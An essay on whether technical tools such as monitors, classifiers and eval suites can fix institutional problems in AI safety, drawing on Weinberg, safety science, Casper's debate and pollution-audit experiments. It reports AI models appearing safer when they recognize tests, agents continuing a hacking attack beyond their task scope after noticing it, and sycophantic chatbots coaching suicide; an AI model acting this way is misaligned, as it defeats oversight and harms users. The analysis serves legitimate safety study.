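# Technical fixes for institutional problems in AI safety

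## What a technical fix is and what an institutional problem is

A technical fix is a technology that reduces a social or organizational problem while people and organizations behave much as they did before. Seat belts, for example, save lives in crashes without making anyone a better driver. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, a good deal of the work goes into roughly similar tools, such as software that watches AI systems for misbehavior and pre-release tests of what a model can do. Some of the dangers these tools address come from the technology itself. Others are institutional, meaning they come from the companies that build it and depend on who makes decisions, who pays and who can stop the work. The question of how much technology can help with institutional problems predates AI.

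### Weinberg's technological fix

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). That August, riots had broken out in the Watts neighborhood of Los Angeles after police treated a Black motorist harshly. Weinberg noticed that riots seemed to come in hot weather, and he wrote to officials proposing air conditioners for some 150,000 slum dwellings, at a cost of about $40 million. He admitted that the idea might sound cynical. He meant it as a temporary measure, to allow time for slower social changes that could bring lasting improvement.

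Weinberg later defined a technological fix as "a means for resolving a societal problem by adroit use of technology" with little or no change in social behavior (*Beyond the Technological Fix*, 1978). In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (2024), Sætra and Selinger add that such a fix makes only minimal use of political power or economic incentives.

Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) favors such fixes mostly because they require far fewer people to change their minds. A social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that harm society. The usual remedies (laws, education, moral appeals) require persuading or forcing each of them to give up something now for a common benefit later. Weinberg's earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), adds that technical projects have a plain test of success. A rocket reaches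 orbit or blows up on the launching pad, whereas it is hard to say when a city is renewed enough.

Weinberg's leading example was the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that a doctor inserts once. The pill works only if a woman stays motivated to take it every day, while the device requires a single decision. Weinberg acknowledged that a woman still had to want the device, and that it dealt with only part of the problem where a man's standing depended on how many children he had. He also wrote that technical fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology "will never replace social engineering," though it can give the people who reform laws and organizations more options and more time.

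### Institutional problems

Economists use "institution" to mean rules rather than buildings or companies. *Institutions* (North, 1991) defines institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction." Some are formal, like laws and property rights, and some are informal, like customs and codes of conduct. Together they set incentives, which are what a person stands to gain or lose by acting one way rather than another. A company has its own institutions, including pay schemes, reporting lines and unwritten habits, such as whether people bring bad news to the boss. An institutional problem is one caused by the incentives, rules, lines of authority or culture of an organization or industry.

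Problems of this sort can lead to accidents even when every component works as its designers specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI this and other findings from safety science, a discipline that studies disasters in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the paper's examples is a machine learning model for allocating care to high-risk patients, which used the cost of each patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried explicitly about bias and still missed this. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because cost was a poor measure of need.

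Incentives cause harm more directly. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the MAX-8 version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

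The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known of the risk, but the launch went ahead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, on whose investigation Kroll and colleagues draw, described a "normalization of deviance," in which an organization gradually comes to treat warning signs as ordinary. A better seal would have saved the shuttle, but it would not have kept NASA from launching with another known flaw.

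Histories like these show that an organization can undermine sound engineering or sit on a warning. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because inquiries follow accidents, not flights that a good seal kept safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, concludes more generally that engineers can design safety only into or across whole systems, never solely into AI models. Even if right, that conclusion doesn't settle how much harm a good tool prevents inside a badly run system.

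Weinberg's reasoning is also harder to apply to companies. He was comparing one device with millions of people. In a company, there may be only a dozen people whose behavior matters, so changing it looks less hopeless than changing the habits of a nation. But the same people probably choose the tool, pay for it, and decide what happens when it raises an alert.

### Monitors, classifiers and eval suites

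An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks what users or AI systems do and sends alerts, usually to human reviewers. It reads messages, commands and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning an AI model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents it uses internally, which are AI systems that write and run software with some access to the company's own systems. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, this monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and tool use within 30 minutes of the end of a session, assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity level, and alerts teams at the company. The agent has already acted by then, so the review can limit damage or prevent a repeat but can't stop the original action.

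A classifier sorts inputs or outputs into categories, such as allowed and harmful. It typically scores each item, such as a user's request or a model's draft answer. If the score passes a threshold, other software blocks the item or flags it for review. Often the user gets a refusal and no employee sees the result.

The "AUC" in the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper stands for "area under the curve," a common measure of classifier performance. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a company using the classifier has to pick one. If blocked customers complain and unblocked harms go unseen, the company has a reason to set the threshold so high that an excellent classifier stops very little.

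An evaluation (eval) suite is a set of tests that developers or outside testers run on an AI model, usually before release. They give the whole model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, to measure its dangerous abilities or its behavior. The resulting scores and examples go to the developer's staff, then to whoever decides on release, and sometimes to governments or the public. Some companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which test results or risks require which safeguards, delays or halts. Without such a commitment, executives may respond to a bad score as they see fit.

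### From a signal to an action

A signal from any of these tools makes a difference only after four steps: detect, interpret, decide and act. Detecting means registering that something may be wrong. Interpreting means working out what the signal means, and in particular whether it is a false positive, an alert or block triggered by something harmless. Deciding means choosing a response, which requires authority, so the warning may first have to go to someone more senior, which is called escalation. Acting means carrying out the response, for instance by suspending an account or postponing a release.

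Interpreting a monitor's alerts can take more effort than one would expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of those and wrongly flags one in 200 harmless sessions. That produces about 5,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than two in a hundred alerts are real. Whether anyone finds the 95 harmful sessions among the alerts depends on how many reviewers the company employs and how much time it gives them for each alert.

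Incentives matter most in the steps after interpretation. Suppose a factory has a smoke alarm and a manager who loses $500 of her bonus each time she stops the production line. The alarm detects smoke, but she must judge whether it comes from a fire or from someone's welding, decide whether to stop the line, and give the order. A fire would cost her $5,000 in lost pay and reputation, and stopping the line in time would prevent it. If she considers only her own losses, she will stop the line when the chance of a fire is above 10 percent, because $500 is 10 percent of $5,000. A stoppage costs the owners $10,000 and a fire would cost them $2 million, so they would want her to stop the line whenever the chance is above half a percent.

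Suppose that three alarms in a hundred are real. The owners would want the line to stop whenever the alarm sounds, but the manager will keep it running. The factory burns down even though the alarm detects smoke perfectly well.

Engineers could wire the alarm to the line's power supply, so that smoke stops production without anyone's approval. Technology can therefore act on a problem as well as detect it, as classifiers do when they automatically block requests. But the bonus rule remains, and it now gives the manager a reason to have the alarm disconnected or made less sensitive. Somebody needs both the authority and the motive to refuse her.

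### Substitutes and complements

A tool is a substitute for an institutional change if it makes that change unnecessary. It is a complement if it works only, or works better, alongside one. In the factory, a better detector could be either. Suppose the owners buy one that catches the same fires with far fewer false alarms, so that one alarm in five is real. A 20 percent chance of fire is above the manager's 10 percent cutoff, so she now stops the line. The owners have solved their problem without changing her bonus, much as Weinberg would have hoped. But if each stoppage costs her $1,500 instead of $500, her cutoff is 30 percent, and she will ignore the new detector too unless the owners also change her bonus.

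Changing the bonus rule also costs money. Without any penalty for stoppages, the manager will stop the line at every alarm. With the old detector, that means about 32 needless stoppages for each fire caught, at a cost of about $320,000. This is much less than the $2 million cost of a fire, but the better detector reduces it to $40,000. The better detector, which was useless under the $1,500 penalty, is therefore valuable once the penalty is gone, and here it complements the change in the bonus rule.

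In long-distance trade, for example, North writes that merchants dealing with strangers in foreign ports came to rely on standardized weights and measures, and also on notaries, consuls and merchant courts. A standard weight let a buyer discover that he had received less than he had paid for, and a court gave the seller a reason not to cheat him.

It also matters whose behavior the tool leaves unchanged. Both Weinberg and his later opponents claim Ralph Nader, the lawyer who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, as an ally. Weinberg credited him with seeing that a safer car reduces deaths faster, and probably more surely, than teaching people to drive carefully. Kroll and colleagues credit him with treating road deaths as a problem for which responsibility is spread across society, including carmakers. The two readings are compatible because a safer car can substitute for a change in drivers'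 behavior, but carmakers still have to build it.

Weinberg made a similar distinction in his own field, nuclear energy. He thought that technical measures, such as mixing reactor fuel with a non-fissile isotope or a very radioactive contaminant, would quite likely stop small groups from diverting it to make weapons. He judged such measures important but insufficient to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and he also called for political and institutional mechanisms. A likely reason is that a government may own a plant that can purify the fuel, which a thief would not have. A comparable distinction may apply to AI companies. A company usually wants its block on a malicious stranger's request to hold, but it has schedule and revenue reasons not to act when its own tests find a danger in a model it is about to sell.

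Whether a tool substitutes for new incentives or complements them is an empirical question, because it depends on factors outside the tool's specifications, like the size of the manager's penalty. A direct way to find out is to compare four groups of similar workplaces that get the tool, new incentives, both, or neither. The tool is a substitute if it does as well alone as it does with new incentives, and a complement if it achieves little alone but much in combination with them.

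## Arguments for and against technical fixes

Much of the debate about technical fixes rests on general arguments about what technology can and can't do, because comparisons of workplaces with and without a tool are expensive and still fairly rare. Some of these arguments are decades old, and others come from a dispute within AI safety over whether the field puts too much effort into the models and too little into the companies and governments around them.

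### Solutionism

Critics of technical fixes often accuse their promoters of solutionism, the habit of treating complex social problems as if each had a technical solution, often before asking what the problem is. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the term in his 2013 book about Silicon Valley, *To Save Everything, Click Here*. In *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, Siffels and Sharon (2024) stress that Morozov accused solutionists of inventing problems, as well as of expecting gadgets to cure deep ones. For example, once someone sells sensors that record the light, noise and temperature in a bedroom, ordinary sleep becomes something to optimize.

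Siffels and Sharon followed the Dutch government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app through policy documents from April to December 2020. In early April, the health workers who traced infected people's contacts couldn't keep up, and the health minister announced an app to support them. When the app came out that fall, officials no longer mentioned the staff shortage and described the app as a way to find contacts faster and more completely than the staff could. The government also loosened its standard of success. At first it hoped that 60 percent of people would use the app, but by late April it planned to start using the app and then see how effective it was. The plan for a smartphone app never changed, and the staff shortage became what Siffels and Sharon call an "orphan problem."

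Changing the goal isn't always a mistake. Officials may have learned in those months that missed contacts mattered more than overworked staff, and a history of policy documents can't show how many infections the app prevented. But the case makes Morozov's rather sweeping charge testable. A company that buys an automated monitor because its reviewers can't keep up could write down beforehand how far the backlog should shrink. If a year later it reports only how many sessions the monitor scans, it has probably changed the problem to suit the tool.

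Sætra and Selinger think Morozov's definition of solutionism includes too much, such as a judgment about entrepreneurs' motives, which outsiders can rarely know. They prefer two neutral definitions. A techno-fix leaves social norms alone, whereas techno-solutionism is an attempt to change them, with great optimism about science and engineering. Capturing industrial carbon dioxide emissions would be a fix, and actively managing the planet's climate would be techno-solutionism. In AI, a filter on a chatbot is a fix, while a plan to let computers run a country's economic policy is techno-solutionist. Either might be a good or a bad idea, and a critic would have to show which. Most writers still follow Morozov's usage.

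Sætra and Selinger also accuse critics of treating past failures as proof that future fixes must fail, and of underrating how hard it is to change behavior quickly. One of their examples is the early streetcar, which was open, so passengers jumped on while it was moving and some fell off. Howard Scott, the founder of the Technocracy movement, pointed out that a closed car would keep people off the platforms, which bans and fines had failed to do.

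Few technical fixes are as self-contained as a closed streetcar. In *The Future for Fixing*, Johnston (2020) concludes that people have repeatedly had to adapt their own arrangements to support fixes that promoters presented as purely technical. He is skeptical of "smart cities" full of sensors partly because the water and electricity departments that dig up the roads may barely know about each other's work.

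### The abstraction traps

Computer scientists routinely use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this practice misleads the designers of "fair" machine learning, and they describe five traps that designers can fall into. In their view, only a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organizations and rules through which it operates, can be fair or unfair.

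The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system. Many US courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear if released before trial. The developers may guarantee that the tool treats racial groups equally at a given threshold. But judges make the decision, and they sometimes ignore the score or depart from it in biased ways. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants. If judges reject a quarter of those recommendations for Black defendants and a tenth for white ones, and otherwise follow the tool, they release 45 percent of Black defendants and 54 percent of white ones, even though the tool recommended release at equal rates.

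Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool where its assumptions don't hold, which can happen even when they move it from one court district to another. In the formalism trap, they replace a contested idea, such as fairness, with a formula. The news organization ProPublica criticized COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, because its error rates differed between groups. Its developer called it fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics can't settle which measure a court ought to care about. In the ripple effect trap, designers overlook how people change their behavior once a tool is in use.

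The solutionism trap is the most basic of the five. UNICEF's guide *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, which draws on the paper, describes it as failing to recognize "the possibility that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology." A team that starts by asking how to improve a classifier won't find out that, for example, selling the model to fewer customers would have prevented more harm.

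This is hard to dispute, but it only gives designers a reason to consider doing without the tool, not to expect that they will usually do better without it. Laws and procedures can also fall into the framing trap. A rule that judges must release low-risk defendants achieves little if judges find ways around it, as they do with risk scores. The traps are most useful as advice about measurement. Whether the remedy is software or a rule, one should count the releases or the injuries, not just check that the remedy works as written.

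### Vaccines, reading lessons and the three rules

The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson tried to work out in advance which technical fixes would succeed. They published three rules in the journal *Nature* in December 2008, which Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists in full. In paraphrase:

- The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that leads from the problem to the solution.
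- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standard technical core that people already have.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrasted vaccination with teaching children to read. As ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains, vaccines work reliably because they deal with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease. The nurse who gives the injection doesn't need to be an immunologist, and vaccination succeeds in the United States despite what Sarewitz and Nelson called a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system." The benefits are clear enough for doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers to coordinate around them, and vaccination has advanced despite opposition since its earliest days. Researchers have been improving the same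 basic technology for more than two centuries, starting from trial and error and folk wisdom rather than a theory of immunity.

Researchers have also studied reading extensively, but no method of teaching it has dominated for long. Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that the teaching of reading had become more effective over a century. Knowledge about reading can improve results only through teachers' training, incentives, school organization and public policy, which makes progress much harder. For problems that don't meet their rules, they advised governments to treat research as a long-term effort with a significant chance of failure.

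Two examples with known outcomes can't establish a rule, but Sarewitz and Nelson also made a recommendation that could be tested later. According to Hill, they applied their rules to climate change and concluded that research should focus on removing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar power has become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air still remove only a tiny fraction of yearly emissions. Subsidies contributed a lot to solar power's success, and the outcome doesn't refute the rules, but it suggests that even Sarewitz and Nelson could apply them and favor the wrong technology.

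### Applying the rules to a classifier and an eval suite

A classifier that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon works well if the problem is that this chatbot might give them to somebody. It blocks the answer automatically, so nobody at the company has to notice an alert or overrule a sales manager. The classifier does much less if the problem is that somebody might build a weapon, because that person can turn to another company's model and may also be able to ask for the information in pieces. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research in which individually safe answers revealed harmful information when combined.

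The criteria for judging a classifier are only partly clear. Testers can count how many known attacks get through and how many harmless requests the classifier blocks. Almost everyone agrees that a recipe for nerve gas is harmful, but people disagree about a crude joke or a chemistry student's question about toxins. Even if they agreed on every case, the company would have to decide how many students it is willing to refuse for each attacker it stops, and it can't get that number from a formula. Harms that the classifier misses may also never be noticed, whereas an outbreak of measles usually is.

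Classifiers have a standard technical core. Engineers have trained software to sort text since the early spam filters, and an improvement at one company can probably help others. But classifiers also have theoretical limits. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but acknowledges that worst-case results like this don't rule out success in more restricted settings. A filter could also be useful without catching every harmful prompt, just as vaccines are useful without stopping every infection.

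An eval suite fits the rules much less well. Suppose a company tests a new model and learns that it can break into hospital computers. Nobody is safer until somebody acts on the result, and that depends on training, incentives and organization, as teaching does. The suite is more like a diagnostic test than a vaccine. A company can make action more likely by committing in a safety framework to halt above a certain score, but then much of the protection comes from the commitment.

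A test score doesn't measure how much harm the tests prevent, even though it looks like a clear criterion. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that a model can look safer than it is if it recognizes a test. The technical core is also less settled. Developers share a general method of setting tasks and scoring the results, but they have to keep writing new tasks as models become too capable for the old ones.

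If the rules are right, the same classifier should work about equally well in careful and careless companies, provided they all turn it on and use the same threshold. The benefit of an eval suite should vary much more between companies. Anyone with access to several companies' records could test this. The threshold condition is important, though, because a careless company may well choose a lax threshold. An automated monitor would resemble the classifier if it can stop an action by itself, and the eval suite if it only sends alerts.

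### Safety as a property of the whole organization

Kroll and colleagues would object to judging tools one at a time, because they see safety as an emergent property: it arises from how parts interact and can't be determined by examining any single part. A safety tool is also one more part that can fail. In 2024, for example, a badly formatted update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transportation and finance.

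Alignment training, filters and benchmark scores all concern parts of a system. Kroll and colleagues consider good parts necessary but not enough to establish safety. They also ask what use a voluntary test is if executives routinely release products that fail it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes its fellow Jeffrey Snover making a similar point: "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are."

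Kroll and colleagues point to research on "high-reliability organizations," which can sustain strong safety records even though they know that some of their technology is unreliable. Their staff check one another's work, treat small irregularities as warnings and know who is accountable for each decision. Large technology companies use a related method, the "error budget," for their online services. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that limit, the company can delay new features until the service is stable again. Executives can often override this, but the company must then hold a formal review. The method relies on software to measure the downtime and on managers to honor the limit.

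Still, no institution can make an unreliable model reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI agent takes a million actions a day and that one in a thousand is harmful. Fifty reviewers each check 200 actions a day and catch 90% of the harmful ones they see. If they pick actions at random, they will catch about nine of the thousand harmful actions. To reduce the remaining harmful actions to 100 a day, the company would need 5,000 reviewers. A model that errs a tenth as often would achieve the same result without any reviewers. The company can instead keep the unreliable model away from work where mistakes would be serious. This institutional remedy doesn't require better technology, but the company gives up whatever the model would have earned from that work.

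Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in organizational remedies. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent wasn't sincere. Written documentation of risks can turn into an empty ritual, and managers can't simply install a "safety culture". The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which checks work on submarine hulls, could be cited as a success. Kroll and colleagues report that the only submarine covered by the program to be lost in an accident was the *Scorpion*, after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster.

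The claim that safety is emergent would be hard to test, because almost any accident involves some interaction between parts. The narrower claim that organization matters more than equipment is testable. If it is true, accident rates should differ more between organizations with the same equipment than between types of equipment within one organization. Airlines that fly the same aircraft would be a good test case.

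### Casper's case for institutions

In March 2025, the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that AI safety is a never-ending institutional challenge. He criticized the field's focus on alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve their operators' goals and intentions. He wrote that alignment is enough only if those operators are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if AI's wider effects on society cause no catastrophe. He doubts that either condition will hold. Powerful technologies have tended to spread, so he argues that some developers will eventually be reckless or malicious, and that aligned models would serve them too. He compares aligned AI with nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities as its users wish. The danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He would therefore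 prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability, and disaster preparation.

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied in the comments that hardly anyone in the field believes that alignment is enough. Casper answered that he was judging people by what they do. Byrnes pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had moved from technical alignment to governance, and guessed that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, steered people toward each in about equal numbers. Another commenter wrote that he works on technical problems because he is relatively good at them, but that almost all his donations go toward better governance. Counting jobs and grants could settle much of this disagreement.

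The AI researcher David Krueger, like Casper, complains that the AI safety community made predictable mistakes by ignoring structural causes of risk, such as being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competition. A person can agree that alignment isn't enough and still make this mistake, so Byrnes's reply doesn't fully answer Krueger's complaint.

Byrnes also compared alignment research to the development of BSL-4 laboratories, which take the strictest precautions against dangerous germs. On this argument, BSL-4 is still worthwhile even though some scientists study dangerous viruses with weaker precautions, and some people should make the precautions cheaper and easier to use while others press laboratories to adopt them. Casper agreed that such protocols are good to have, but said that AI companies' focus on alignment was out of proportion to its usefulness.

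The right amount of alignment research depends partly on how good existing methods are. Casper thinks it more likely than not that they are already good enough. Byrnes strongly disagrees, and said Casper should have argued this separately from his point about institutions. Some recent evidence supports Byrnes's view. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. AI agents kept taking part in the attack after identifying it as outside the intended scope of their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But Casper's claim is about the best available methods, so an incident like this counts against it only if the developer was using them.

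In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Casper predicted that for every catastrophe AI causes unforeseeably while well-meaning people follow best practices, 10 or 100 will come from people who neglect best practices or want to do harm. He pointed to three recent incidents: ChatGPT became so sycophantic that it sometimes coached users in suicide, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok let users make fake nude pictures of real people. He said that by the end of 2023, researchers understood such problems well enough to prevent them.

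One could test this on a long list of incidents, with raters who decide what counted as best practice before they learn what went wrong. The results might not apply to catastrophes, though, which may have different causes from smaller and more frequent failures. Shapira objected that Casper's outlook assumes people can try again after a mistake, which a superintelligent system might not allow. Casper replied that even then, the disaster would probably come from someone who hadn't used the available safeguards.

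Casper's best example is image generators. In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with filtered training data, filters on users' requests and bans for misuse. Casper, who has studied the field, found no sign that any online community consistently used DALL-E 2 to make deepfakes. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, was released that August, with a good deal of pornography in its training data. People then built more models and wrote guides, and it is now easy to make fake nude images of someone without their consent. OpenAI's safeguards worked on its own product but did very little about the wider problem.

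This is good evidence that one careful company can't make a whole market safe, but it isn't evidence against the safeguards, which worked where a company used them. A law could have required other developers to adopt them, but only because engineers had already shown that they worked. Casper himself spends about half his time on technical research, including work on safeguards that still hold when someone retrains a freely available model to be harmful.

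Casper also argues that alignment research can make things worse, and says he would halt the part that aims to make superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. One reason is the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because they made steam power cheaper. Safer models might similarly encourage companies to deploy far more of them. If research halves the risk of each use, total risk rises by 50 percent if companies triple their use, but falls by 25 percent if use grows by only half. Casper finds an increase in total risk very plausible but gives no measurements. Aviation is a counterexample. People fly far more than they did in the 1970s, partly because flying is safer, yet fewer die in airliner crashes each year.

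Another commenter on Casper's post thought his worries about institutions would soon be obsolete, because systems much smarter than people would solve most coordination problems. This is close to what Sætra and Selinger call techno-solutionism. This view also makes alignment more important, since somebody would have to make sure those systems were trying to help.

### Aligned models in a complicated society

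Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that even aligned models could do harm through their interactions with people, institutions and one another. One example is predictive policing, where software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers observe more crime where there are more of them, so the software sends still more to the same area. Ensign and colleagues showed that this can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Großmann also notes that many institutions depend on some tasks being laborious. Few people had the time to send a government agency hundreds of comments on a proposed rule, but AI makes this easy enough to overwhelm the agency, even if each comment is acceptable for a model to write.

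Groups of AI agents raise a similar problem. Shen and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, built single agents and teams from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its Claude models. The teams achieved business goals more effectively than the single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose," meaning that aligned parts don't necessarily add up to an aligned whole. He concedes that none of the experiments he cites proves that the agents started out perfectly aligned. But they do show that ordinary safety training may not carry over from one agent to a team, and researchers can test this for any new model by running it alone and in a team.

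He also argues that rare failures matter at scale. A model that does something harmful in one conversation out of a million would do so a thousand times a day if people had a billion conversations with it daily.

Few safety measures are sufficient on their own. Seat belts save many lives, though they don't guarantee safety. Cutting harmful conversations from a million a day to a thousand would be a big improvement, even though a thousand is still bad. Großmann accepts that many uses don't require perfect behavior, and he wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures. His own proposals don't guarantee safety either. They include monitoring AI's effects on society after release, holding the people who deploy agents responsible, and having developers and affected institutions respond together when something goes wrong. An agency flooded with comments might do best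 to limit how many each person can submit, but it would probably need software to check who is submitting them.

### Incentives and the pace of reform

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, recommends sorting AI's problems by cause. It treats a model's tendency to confuse facts or fall for simple tricks as a technological problem, and who benefits from AI and who pays for its energy as questions of incentives. In the essay's example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give her five times as many patients and fire four of her colleagues. The technology would be the same in both cases, and market incentives would determine how it was used.

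The distinction is useful but not always clear. The essay lists flattery as a technological problem but says developers choose to train models that please users. If flattery keeps customers, developers may not use a training method that reduces it. The essay also describes Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions developed without a profit motive. If incentives are the main cause of flattery, publicly funded models should flatter less than commercial models of similar ability, which researchers could test. The two kinds of choice are also less independent than the essay suggests. Managers can't give a doctor five times as many patients if she has to check everything the assistant writes, so a more reliable assistant would make the firings more likely.

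The essay's proposed reforms include higher taxes on profits, strong antitrust enforcement and a legal duty for companies to serve more than their majority shareholders. All of these would probably take years of political struggle. Weinberg wrote, in a line that Sætra and Selinger quote, that with a technical fix "one does not wait around trying to change people's minds." A company can add a classifier to its product without waiting for a legislature, and even a mediocre tool can prevent harm in the meantime.

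A technical fix also risks making reform less urgent. Casper raises this concern, saying that alignment research lets companies talk about safety without confronting the problems in their business models. Suppose a tool would prevent 30 percent of some harm starting now, and a reform would prevent 80 percent starting in five years. Over ten years, the tool alone would prevent three years' worth of harm, and the reform alone would prevent four. Together they would prevent 5.8 years' worth, assuming the tool still stopped 30 percent of the harm the reform missed. But if the tool led politicians to delay the reform by four years, the total would drop to about 3.6, and people would have been better off without the tool.

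Researchers could estimate how long a technical fix delays reform, for example by comparing how soon a reform passed in states where companies adopted a tool and in states where they didn't. They might find that some tools speed up reform, since legislators could hardly have required seat belts, for instance, before anyone had made one.

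## Field experiments on monitoring with and without changed incentives

People would disagree much less about monitors if they knew whether a monitor improves behavior when nothing else changes. Economists and other social scientists have tested this in randomized field experiments, mostly in India and none at an AI company. Researchers randomly choose which workplaces or workers get a tool or a new rule, then compare them with the rest. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is probably an effect of the tool or rule.

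### A simple model of deterrence

The simplest model of deterrence assumes that people break rules when it pays. A monitor then changes somebody's behavior only if

probability of detection × probability of a response × penalty > gain from misbehaving.

The left side is the expected penalty. The probability of a response is the chance that someone with authority imposes the penalty after learning of the violation.

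Suppose a factory saves $8,000 a year by leaving its smoke filters off, and the fine for doing so is $50,000. Inspectors catch the violation one time in five, but the regulator fines only 2 percent of the violators it learns about. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $200, so the owner leaves the filters off. If a perfect monitor detected every violation, the owner would still leave them off, because the expected penalty would rise only to $1,000.

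The monitor would still make it easier to change the owner's mind. With it, the regulator would have to fine more than 16 percent of known violators, compared with more than 80 percent with inspectors alone. If the regulator already fined half of them, adding the monitor would raise the expected penalty from $5,000 to $25,000 and would be enough by itself to change the owner's mind.

The model leaves out a good deal. People may behave better on camera out of embarrassment or pride, even if nobody would punish them. They may also change the probabilities, for example by breaking the monitor or finding a supervisor who will excuse them.

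### Who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up a system of private pollution audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

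An auditor paid by the firm it audits has a conflict of interest. It may lose a client by reporting a violation, while a reputation for leniency attracts new ones. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and employers pay for bias audits of their hiring software. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Gujarat had some safeguards, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and the threat of losing certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

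Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They kept 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
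- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

None of this involved new measuring equipment. The engineers who rechecked the readings used the same methods as the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter of smoke. When engineers rechecked these plants, 59 percent of their readings were above the limit. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, the reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants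 that weren't paying it. This makes it unlikely that the reforms simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

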